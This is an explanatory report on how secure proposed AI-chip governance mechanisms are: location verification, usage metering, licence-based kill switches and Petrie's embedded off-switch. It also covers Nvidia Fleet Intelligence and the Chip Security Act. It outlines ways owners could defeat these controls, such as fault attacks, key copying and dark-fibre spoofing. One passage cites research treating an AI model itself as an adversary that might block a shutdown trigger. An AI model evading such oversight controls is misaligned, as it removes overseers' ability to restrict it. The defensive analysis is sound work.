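# Security of AI chip kill switches and location verification against side channels and covert channels

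## The mechanisms, the chip hardware behind them, and the ways it could be reached

An on-chip governance mechanism is a function in an AI chip, or attached to one, that lets an outside party verify or limit how the chip's holder uses it. Governments and researchers have proposed such mechanisms to enforce export controls, check what developers report about large training runs, and let states verify an agreement on AI development. Under most proposals, the chip would prove roughly where it is, report how much work it has done, or stop working once its authorisation lapses. Policy writers often call the stopping function a kill switch.

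All of these functions depend on small security processors, signed firmware and secret keys, and that hardware sits in a rack the outside party does not control. It is still an open question whether a chip owner, a thief or a program running on the chip can get at those parts, and what each could then do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verification of chip location, anti-tamper hardware and enforcement of limits on compute use among the field's unsolved problems. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed twenty proposed mechanisms and judged software-based location checks achievable in the near term, and on-chip metering and built-in off-switches plausible but still without working prototypes.

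### Inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100, the standard example in this literature, has 80 billion transistors. Its compute units multiply and add, performing thousands of operations at a time, and stacks of fast memory in the same package hold the model and its intermediate results. A program called the driver runs on the server's main processor (the host), sends work to the compute units, and arranges the movement of data in and out. The driver is ordinary server software, so in a normal installation whoever administers the machine can alter or replace it.

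A security processor is a small separate processor on the chip that checks firmware, holds keys and signs reports. Nvidia publishes little about its own. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the H100's design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by instrumenting the open-source parts of the driver, intercepting traffic between the software and the chip, and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents. They found that the H100 divides these tasks among several small controllers, which Nvidia calls the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor and SEC2.

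The driver delivers firmware to these controllers by placing the image in unprotected memory and sending the chip its address and signatures. A security processor then copies the image in and verifies it before any of it runs. A hostile driver can supply a bad image or none, but it cannot get a bad one to run as long as the check works. Once running, part of the firmware occupies a reserved region of the same memory that holds the user's data, so only access control separates the two.

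### Signed boot and attestation

Firmware is the software that runs on a chip's internal processors, as distinct from the programs a user loads. With signed boot, the chip runs firmware only after checking its digital signature. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key that it keeps, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Each stage of start-up checks the next. The first stage, called the root of trust, is unchangeable circuitry and code on which all the later checks depend. On some H100 boards, a separate microcontroller also checks the first piece of firmware, so two independent checks must pass.

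Firmware with a valid signature can still have bugs, because the signature only establishes who issued it. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so chips also need rollback protection, a stored record that makes them reject versions older than a set number.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, of its identity and the firmware it has loaded. The verifier, who might be a cloud customer or a regulator, first sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that an old reply can't be passed off as a new one. During start-up, the chip has already computed a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) of each piece of firmware and configuration. It collects these measurements in a report (64 records on the H100), binds the report to the nonce, and signs it with its attestation key.

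The verifier can trace that key back to Nvidia. Nvidia burns a unique secret into fuses on each chip during manufacture. At start-up, the chip combines this secret with measurements of its early firmware to derive the attestation key, so different early firmware yields a different key. A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to the chip's fused identity, and that identity to Nvidia's root certificate. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then checks the report's signature and compares each hash with the reference values Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware version; any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

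The measurements cover only the software loaded at launch, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of attestation. If an attacker corrupts the firmware's working memory after launch, the launch hashes stay the same, so the report does not reveal the corruption.

Nvidia built this machinery for confidential computing mode, which isolates and encrypts a customer's workload from the operator of the machine. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs, which the H100 system that Gu and colleagues tested did not support. The mode is not designed to stop an operator who controls the host from denying service, or to stop someone from opening the chip package and probing its internals. A cloud customer can accept both limits, since a provider that cuts off its own machines mostly harms its own business. They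 are a much more serious problem for a regulator who wants to stop or locate a chip against its owner's wishes.

### Location, metering and shutdown

Delay-based location verification bounds a chip's distance from a known server by timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a time *t* comes from a distance of at most *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A one-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 150 kilometres, or about 100 if the signal travels through optical fibre. Measurements from several servers narrow the region. Congestion and roundabout routes make a chip look farther away than it is. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that a regulator can treat a slow reply as a failure to rule out a forbidden location. They worry more about unusually fast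 private lines, which can make a chip look closer than it is if the server converts delay to distance by assuming ordinary internet routes. The timing also locates only whoever holds the signing key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies a private key on the chip as the main security requirement, and finds it unclear whether current chips could protect one from a physical attacker.

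Usage metering counts what the chip does and reports the total with the chip's digital signature. GPUs already contain performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory transfers and traffic between chips, but engineers built them for debugging, and the user can reset them. A secure meter would prevent the user from doing so. Clock cycles are convenient to count because the chip tracks them easily and they follow the volume of training arithmetic fairly well. The total also has to survive a power cut, which is difficult because flash memory wears out under constant rewriting. O'Gara and colleagues propose saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and using a capacitor to power one last save when the supply fails.

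Shutdown mechanisms make a chip stop or run slowly when some condition holds. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated slowing an Nvidia A100. Cutting individual memory resources to an eighth of normal reduced performance on typical language-model workloads by up to 80 per cent. Intel On Demand is a related commercial product that already exists, under which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they own. For security purposes, the proposals differ in the event that triggers the stop.

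### A command to stop, or a licence to run

A shutdown command is a message the authority sends to turn a chip off. In a data centre, the message passes through the host and its network, so the machine's operator can drop it. Ma and colleagues, whose throttle needs a trigger, concede that a human adversary or an AI model may try to intercept or block an external one. Signing the command keeps others from forging it but does not ensure that it arrives. Smuggled chips are even harder to reach. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that nobody has a reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

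Under licence-based shutdown, the chip stops or slows unless someone renews its authorisation. In Petrie's version, a circuit on the chip generates a nonce and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authorising body, which signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The circuit checks the signature against a public key wired into the silicon and, if the signature is valid, adds a fixed amount to a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each authorised operation. When it runs out, the circuit halts the logic it controls. Old licences can't be reused because a nonce is very unlikely to repeat. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10⁻²⁵.

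Under this scheme, an owner who blocks messages, for example by unplugging a cable, turns off their own chip. To keep it running, they have to forge a licence, corrupt the check or tamper with the allowance, all of which are harder than blocking messages.

Licensing also burdens honest users, because an outage of the licensing service stops their chips too. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days and, as a fallback, carrying nonces and licences by hand on a storage device. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would stop permanently. Enforcement is also slow, since a chip keeps working until it has used up its allowance, and owners could stockpile licences unless the chip has a trustworthy clock and the licences carry an expiry date. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a firmware variant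 that needs no new circuits but depends on signed boot, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory, so a weakness in any of these also weakens the licensing scheme.

### Five meanings of "reaching the firmware"

Arguments about whether someone could "reach" a chip's security firmware often run together achievements that differ greatly in difficulty and in what they break.

An attacker who reads a key or other secret value changes nothing on the chip. How much the theft matters depends on the mechanism. A licence check can work with only a public key, and Petrie points out that this design leaves no secret on the chip to extract. A chip that proves its location or signs its usage report must hold a private key to sign, so it has a secret that an attacker could try to extract.

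Altering code or data is the most powerful of the five. The attacker gets the chip to run different firmware, or changes a value that the firmware relies on, such as the remaining allowance. *BARE-AI* (2026), for example, proposes an on-chip monitor that detects tampering with a model's stored weights. If an adversary exploits the boot chain and compromises the trusted firmware, the monitor's settings are exposed, and the chip has only the protection it had without the monitor.

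Exchanging hidden signals means passing information between two components that the design keeps apart, such as from the security processor to a user's program. Blocking messages takes the least skill because anyone who runs the host can do it. Its effect depends almost entirely on whether the chip stays on or shuts off when messages stop arriving.

Impersonating the chip means producing attestations that a verifier accepts as coming from it. The most obvious way is to copy the chip's attestation key. An owner who could read the key could load it onto a second chip, leave that chip in an approved data centre to respond to the location servers, and use the original anywhere. An attacker could also produce accepted attestations without extracting the key, by exploiting a firmware bug that makes the genuine chip sign statements the attacker chooses.

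### Side channels, covert channels and fault attacks

A side channel is unintended leakage, such as timing or power draw, from which an observer infers a secret. For example, a circuit that signs a message draws slightly different power depending on the bits of the key, and an observer can sometimes recover the key by analyzing those differences statistically over many signatures. Many leaks reveal much less than a key. Gu and colleagues timed encrypted transfers between the host and an H100 and found that large ones took noticeably longer than small ones, so an observer on the host might learn something about transfer sizes. A side channel only carries information out, so it can expose a secret, and a stolen key can allow impersonation, but it cannot change firmware.

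A covert channel is a hidden path over which two cooperating components communicate although the design forbids it. One component might vary its workload in a pattern while another measures the resulting changes in temperature or delay and decodes them as bits. A program on the compute units can modulate the chip's power draw, but a security processor running its intended firmware has no routine for reading the pattern as a message or acting on it. A covert channel therefore gives no write access by itself. It becomes useful to an attacker who has already planted something at the far end, through a prior compromise or with an insider's help, and wants to move data out or instructions in unnoticed.

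In a fault attack, an attacker deliberately causes a physical error so that a circuit skips or miscalculates a check. A brief disturbance of the supply voltage or a laser pulse can cause the error, and Petrie lists licence verification among the likely targets. Some faults need no laboratory, because certain patterns of memory access can flip bits in neighbouring cells. The attacker can then alter data or behaviour, though often only for an instant and often with many failed attempts between successes. An attacker can also sometimes recover a secret key by comparing a correct signature with a miscalculated one made with the same key.

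| | Read a secret | Alter code or data | Exchange hidden signals | Block messages | Impersonate the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Yes | No | No | No | Only with a recovered attestation key |
| Covert channel | Only if a component that holds the secret sends it | No | Yes, with a partner at each end | No | Only if it carries the key out |
| Fault attack | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes, by crashing the receiver | With a recovered key or a forced signature |

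Ordinary software bugs can give an attacker more than any row of this table suggests. If a security processor mishandles a malformed message from the driver, an attacker may be able to write to the processor's memory without measuring leakage or inducing errors.

### Who might try

Security engineers usually assume that a machine's owner wants its protections to work. O'Gara and colleagues stress that this assumption can fail for governance mechanisms, because the people these mechanisms constrain may be the ones holding the hardware.

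A smuggler wants chips to work in a country where they should not be, and to keep working after resale. Smugglers may have no research capacity, but commercial hardware rework exists on some scale. Press reports in late 2023 described assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. A chip owner who operates openly can do more, because they control the host, the driver, the power supply and the network, and can spend years on one device.

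A tenant who rents computing time, or a developer who works on someone else's cluster, can only run code. Ma and colleagues add the AI model itself to this group, as an agent that can execute programs, rewrite its own low-level GPU code and interact with the operating system. They assume that none of these adversaries can reach their throttle, because it has no interface visible to software. The design has to meet this condition, but they do not test whether it does.

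A state laboratory is the best equipped outside attacker because it can open a chip, image its layers and edit individual circuits. It may still struggle to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, since one hidden change to a design can affect a whole production run.

That kind of change may need an insider at the manufacturer, who is already inside every boundary described above. A hardware Trojan, meaning malicious circuitry added during design or fabrication, could bypass any monitor on the same chip, and *BARE-AI* acknowledges that this includes its own. An insider with access to the firmware signing key would not need to change the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that key management in today's confidential computing systems defaults to the hardware vendor.

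These adversaries also differ in how much they mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale from an earlier report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It runs from attackers who spend little and strongly fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who attack openly. Tamper evidence means that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find, whether or not it succeeds. This can deter a company with export licences to lose, but it does not slow a government that has seized a data centre and no longer admits inspectors.

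## The case for using the security features chips already have

Deterring bulk smuggling takes less security than stopping every possible attack, so several researchers and advocates argue that governments can start now with the keys and security processors already in AI accelerators. Brass and Aarne argued this at length in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Aarne, Fist and Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, and Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND took related positions the same year. In Washington, the advocates include the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act.

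The smuggling at issue is a commercial trade. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described its usual form in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may be a handful of GPUs or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. The American export-control office has few investigators, and it could use a list of chips that can't show where they are to decide where to look.

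How much an imperfect check deters cheating depends on who might cheat. IAPS expects that a company that depends on its regulator's goodwill would not try to fool the check. A hostile state would try, but it would have to build and maintain a spoofing operation, and would occasionally make mistakes. Well-funded companies that want to stay hidden fall between these two, and IAPS thinks the check would "probably" deter them, because they would have to keep every chip's apparent position plausible all the time. A registry of who bought each chip and where it should be would make spoofing harder, since a smuggler would then need chips registered close to their real destination.

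This is the weakest step in the argument. IAPS's own table of requirements lists exceptionally secure software or hardware as necessary against that middle group, which includes shell companies. A shell company that plans to vanish after one shipment also has little to fear from a later investigation. The deterrent has to work on companies that stay in business, such as the distributor that sold the chips or a cloud provider that wants an allocation next year.

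### From delay to distance

The usual ways of locating a device fail when its owner wants to deceive the person checking. GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and IAPS cites researchers who built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. Methods based on internet addresses are also cheap to fool. Response times are harder to fake because there is a physical limit on how fast a reply can arrive.

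Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds limits the chip's distance *d* to half of 200*t*:

*d* ≤ 100*t* kilometres

IAPS gives the example of a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip and either installs it in Tokyo or resells it to a buyer in Shanghai. The example uses real network timings and assumes that the nearest trusted server (a "landmark") is in Osaka. The table converts IAPS's one-way times to round trips and adds the real distances and the bound at the speed of light in a vacuum.

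| Chip's real location | Straight-line distance to Osaka | Round trip | Bound at fibre speed | Bound at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | about 400 km | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | about 1,365 km | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If signals travel at fibre speed, the Tokyo chip passes because China's nearest corner lies just outside its 933-kilometre circle. The circle includes part of North Korea, but IAPS considers it extremely unlikely that a chip there could get a reply to Osaka so quickly. The Shanghai chip fails because its 4,848-kilometre circle includes most of China. Its reply gives the regulator a reason to ask where the chip is, but does not prove that it is in China.

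Added delay never makes a chip look nearer, so a smuggler who slows the Shanghai chip's replies only makes the circle bigger. This protection applies when timing is used to rule places out. Some methods instead estimate a position by combining delays from many servers, and an owner can shift that estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay could shift the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. IAPS therefore distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the narrower problem of showing that it is not in a forbidden country, and recommends using timing for the latter as soon as possible.

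### Whether the check is accurate to 50 miles

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund states that timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres), but doesn't explain how it got that figure. At fibre speed, the whole round trip must take at most 0.8 milliseconds to place a chip that precisely.

That time also includes the time the chip takes to receive the nonce, sign it and send the reply out through the host, and each millisecond spent on this adds 100 kilometres to the bound. If signing took five milliseconds, the verifier could conclude only that a chip in the same building as the server was within about 500 kilometres. The verifier can subtract signing time, but no more than the shortest time in which the chip could ever sign. If the verifier subtracts five milliseconds and the chip can sometimes sign in four, the chip could be 100 kilometres farther away than the calculation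 allows.

Random variation in reply times is less of a problem than a long minimum reply time. Every reply gives a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, so the verifier can send many requests, keep the fastest reply, and ignore those slowed by a busy processor or a congested network. The fastest reply still depends on the shortest signing time and the shortest route, and a claim of 50 miles needs measurements of both. The Action Fund points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 but reports no signing times from them.

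Indirect network routes can make the distance bound too loose to be useful, even when the chip responds quickly. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 kilometres apart. It also gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a reply that takes 356 milliseconds could come from anywhere on Earth. Accuracy of 50 miles is therefore plausible for a chip with a good connection to a server in the same city, but not for the method in general.

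Most export enforcement can tolerate a chip that takes several milliseconds to sign its reply. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the closest part of China, so a server there can confirm that a local chip is not in China if the reply arrives within 19 milliseconds. The limit falls to about 12 milliseconds under the stricter assumption that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum rather than in fibre. Verification is harder near borders. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk would need a reply in under a millisecond, and an in-person inspection may work better.

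### Faster routes, false servers and copied keys

A smuggler can use a fast private line to fool a verifier who assumes ordinary internet routes, and such lines are not hard to get. The smuggler can rent dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries only the customer's traffic. IAPS estimates that a strand between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and notes that many of the likely adversaries already have such lines.

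Dark fibre doesn't break the limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, because signals travel no faster in it than in other fibre. But it could shrink the margin. A perfectly straight cable from Shanghai to Osaka would allow a round trip of about 13.7 milliseconds instead of the 48 that IAPS measured, uncomfortably close to the 9.3 from Tokyo. A straight path by radio or laser, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, could take as little as 9.1 milliseconds, less than for a chip that really is in Tokyo. Converting between cable and radio at each end would add time, and IAPS doubts that such links would be practical.

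Using the speed of light in a vacuum in the calculation closes the gap, since no signal can travel faster. But it also makes the check fail for some chips that are where their owners say they are. With a limit of 1,400 kilometres, the check can no longer distinguish the Tokyo chip in IAPS's example from one in Shanghai. Based on its trials with real timings, IAPS thinks such failures could occur in more than half of cases. The remedy is to add servers closer to the chips, so that replies travel a shorter distance.

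IAPS expected several dozen servers to be enough, at a total cost of under $1 million for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the upper figure is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months, according to a *Financial Times* count that Transformer also reports.

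The servers also have to report accurate times, because a verifier who trusts a captured server will accept false ones. IAPS cites work in which control of a third of the servers moved the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Servers in the restricted country would improve coverage but would also be the easiest for its government to seize.

Everything above assumes that the attestation key never leaves the chip. A relay in an approved building doesn't help a smuggler who lacks a copy of the key, because each nonce still has to travel to the real chip and back. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to copy 10,000 keys. This supports the deterrence argument as long as copying each key takes laboratory work, but it would no longer do so if a single software flaw exposed the keys of a whole product line.

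### Licences on existing hardware

A location check does not stop a chip from running, wherever it is. IAPS suggests adding a region lock, which would disable a chip whose location nobody can verify, or limit some of its functions until the owner explains. It mentions a proposal by Kulp and colleagues to slow the chip's data exchange with other chips. This would hurt large training runs most, because they spread the work over many chips.

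RAND's offline licensing is a version of licence-based shutdown in which the chip checks a signed licence locally, with no live connection. Without a valid licence, the chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. A smuggled shipment of 10,000 chips would then provide about as much computing as 100 licensed ones. That removes most of the profit from smuggling without completely disabling an honest owner's chips after a clerical error.

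Licensing is harder to secure on existing chips than location checking. A lock that depends on how long ago the chip last proved its location needs a clock the owner can't turn back, whereas the server can do all the timekeeping for a simple location check. If a smuggled chip stops answering the location servers, that alerts the regulator. But an owner can attack a licence check in private for as long as it takes, and if the attack succeeds, the chip runs without a valid licence. The argument that imperfect security is good enough is therefore stronger for location checks than for licences, unless the licences come with inspections.

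### Confidential computing on several GPUs at once

Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between GPUs in confidential computing mode. Older papers treat the mode as unsuited to serious AI work because earlier chips left this traffic unencrypted, an objection that no longer applies within a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests of the mode on eight B200 GPUs running together. The setup also encrypted data moving to and from the host and the channel that carries commands to the GPU System Processor. The GPUs release their session keys only after the attestation chain is verified.

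The benchmark ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, running a trained model was about 1–3 per cent slower on a well-configured system. Training on all eight GPUs was 10–13 per cent slower, entirely because traffic between them was encrypted. Badly configured software ran 30–40 per cent slower, which may explain some of the mode's poor reputation. The mode also restricts fine-grained timers and disables detailed profiling on the GPU, which removes two convenient ways for a program to observe timing side channels.

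Staff at a firm called Confidential.ai ran the benchmark, and they state that they tested speed and did not audit any security property. They also left out traffic between servers, though a large training run may use thousands of servers. The result therefore supports the modest claim that operators can leave the mode on for many workloads with a tolerable slowdown. A location check might avoid even that slowdown if it needs only the chip's signed reports and not the encryption of everything the chip does.

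### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a tool that uses the GPU's confidential computing functions and estimates location from communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Before its release, TRT World described it as optional software that customers would install themselves. Nvidia planned it first for Blackwell chips and was considering how to support the two generations before them. The company introduced it as Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly to help operators monitor the health of their machines. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could identify which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

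On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began using Fleet Intelligence for that purpose. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool reportedly covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than smugglers are estimated to have moved to China in 2024.

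The announcement largely settles whether a vendor can ship such software, but it is weaker evidence that the software would withstand an owner who wants to cheat. A customer who installs an agent can presumably remove it, so the scheme depends on someone noticing when a chip stops reporting and on a contract that penalises the customer when that happens. Both are realistic for a cloud provider that wants more chips, but less so for a shell company outside the programme, and the requirement covers only some providers.

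### The Chip Security Act

Legislation would extend the obligation beyond the customers Nvidia selects. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export, according to the bill text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

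Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's Republican sponsor submitted to the House Rules Committee in late June, is looser. It gives the department a year and asks for a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Timed replies to a trusted server would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits or attestations from a reliable company that keeps secure control of the chips. The last two give data centres with no outside connection a way to comply. The amendment does not mandate location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, and it lets the department waive the requirements under certain conditions, including an undue burden on American competitiveness. Within two years, the department would also have to report on how vulnerable the mechanisms are to tampering and what it would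 cost to defeat them at scale.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims more for the bill than its wording supports. It tells critics that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and quotes a clause as proof. Under that clause in the June text, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". So the act does not order the department to demand a kill switch, but it does not prohibit a manufacturer from building one either, and another rule in the same list leaves the department's other export-control enforcement powers unchanged. The Action Fund also claims that the act bans backdoors and spyware, but neither word appears in the June text. The nearest provision is only that the act does not direct the department to require anything that would meaningfully undermine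 a chip's cybersecurity.

The Action Fund's claim about the act's practical effect is better supported. A timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is but cannot switch it off. According to Infobae's account of an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*, Foster likewise said that the act would reveal diverted chips but provide no means of disabling them. He also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not comment. Its industry association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March.

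As of 1 December 2026 the act was not law, but its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the bill already included it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), revised wording was still circulating at the end of that month, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Foster plans a stricter proposal for next year that would require every advanced processor to verify an operating licence before it could connect.

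## The case for adding new shutdown and verification circuits

An operating licence of the kind Foster plans is only as secure as the circuit that checks it. On today's chips, the check would run as firmware on a single security processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one way an owner could defeat it. If a chip lacks protection against voltage faults, briefly disturbing its voltage while it checks a firmware signature can make it accept an invalid signature and run code its manufacturer never approved.

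Petrie proposed firmware licensing in 2024 as the fastest way to get an off-switch. By September 2025 he was warning that sophisticated physical attacks could exploit that approach's single points of failure, and he proposed building thousands of copies of the off-switch into the silicon. He is also the lead author of the other detailed proposal for new hardware, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which puts the chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Nobody has yet built either design to the standard its designers want.

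### An off-switch repeated thousands of times

The embedded off-switch moves the licence check into small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls one piece of logic the chip needs. It goes through the licence cycle independently of the other blocks, with its own nonce, licence and usage allowance, and halts that logic when the allowance runs out.

The nonce comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing varies randomly. One published oscillator design needs only about 70 transistors. A microcontroller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, sends them out for signing and distributes the licences that come back. Each block checks its licence with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme.

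Nobody has to trust the microcontroller or the owner's network. They can lose a licence or hold it back, but they can't create one.

The logic that a block controls can be very simple. In Petrie's smallest example, a switch reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left or right. If the switch stops, the data doesn't arrive and the computation fails. Because blocks can control many kinds of logic, engineers can put them in parts of the chip where a small delay does no harm. They can also place the transistors that check the licence right next to those that do the useful work, so that anyone who tries to cut out the licence check risks destroying the working transistors too.

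Licensing every block separately requires many signatures. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authorising body would then sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Dedicated hardware could do this, but the signing keys would be in constant use, which makes them harder to protect than keys in a vault.

### How much of the chip the blocks would use

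A compact ECDSA circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a whole block. The difference leaves about 4,000 for the nonce generator, the allowance counter and everything else. For 10,000 blocks on an H100:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

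Petrie puts this at 0.5 per cent of the chip's area, which is right if the blocks are packed as densely as the rest of the chip. With 1,000 blocks, the share would be 0.05 per cent.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. He notes that designers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to devote chip area, power and engineering effort to resisting leakage and faults, and he thinks the budget "appears tight" once a block includes the same protections. The protections he names are constant-time cryptography, which takes the same time whatever the secret is; random masking, which mixes the secret with random numbers so that power draw no longer depends on it; and glitch detectors, which sense a disturbed supply voltage.

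The first two protect secrets, but Petrie's main block holds no secrets, so measuring its power draw would not help an observer forge a licence. Ansari's objection applies more to fault protection, which every block needs, and to the variants of the design that store secret keys.

He also gives no figure for how large a protected block would be. If it needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 5 per cent of an H100, a real cost on an expensive chip, but 1,000 blocks would use only 0.5 per cent. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the overhead is negligible, and a designer may have to accept fewer blocks, but it doesn't make the off-switch impractical.

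### The attacks Petrie considers

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with hardware expertise and a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. His more ambitious goal is to stop a government that attacks the chips openly. For 10,000 chips, the $1 billion budget comes to $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block if each chip has 10,000 blocks. Skilled laboratory work on every block would cost far more. The table lists the attacks he considers and his answers.

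| Attack | Petrie's answer |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | Tie every licence to a nonce that never repeats |
| Running work only on parts of the chip that no block controls | Audit the layout so that several blocks control every path for computation and data |
| Using voltage or laser faults to skip a licence check | Make the attacker fault thousands of separate circuits; randomise the timing of checks; add detectors that reset the allowance |
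| Editing circuits with an ion beam | Use manufacturing processes with features too fine for most such tools; duplicate the allowance counters; add an enclosure |
| Extracting secrets by probing or from leakage | Store no secret in the main design; elsewhere, give each block its own secret and protect against leakage |
| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Audit the final design, then dismantle and image a sample of chips |
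| Breaking the cryptography, perhaps with a quantum computer | Mix several algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones, and include some blocks that use no cryptography |
| Stealing the signing keys | Require several parties to sign; use different keys for different batches of chips |
| Destroying the signing keys | Keep encrypted backups in several places |
| Cutting off the supply of licences | Issue licences that last for days; prepare emergency routes such as satellite links |

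Repeating the block works well against attacks that take effort for each copy, but it does nothing against a weakness that all the copies share. Someone who steals the signing key can license every block on every chip that uses that key, and a logic error in a common design would affect every copy. An update could fix neither problem, because the key and the circuit are part of the silicon. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches. This would limit the damage from a stolen key, but it conflicts with wiring the key into the chip, since each new key would require a change to the manufacturing masks. Storing the key in fuses programmed after manufacture would avoid this, but Petrie rejects that for the main design because someone could program the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

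The number of blocks an attacker has to defeat also depends on where the blocks are. Petrie argues that if any part of an AI chip is broken, the whole computation will be faulty, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. This is convincing for parts that all computations share, such as the routes data takes across the chip, but less so for the compute units, because manufacturers already sell GPUs with some defective units switched off. An attacker who disabled the blocks in the shared routes and in half of the compute units might have a chip worth using. The audit in the second row of the table would have to rule this out.

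Some of the drawbacks affect honest users. A faulty block could stop a chip that has a valid licence. Each chip would also have to export its nonces, which come to roughly 10 kilobytes for about 1,000 blocks and 160 kilobytes for 10,000. Operators who keep a data centre disconnected from outside networks may worry that other data could leave with the nonces.

### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

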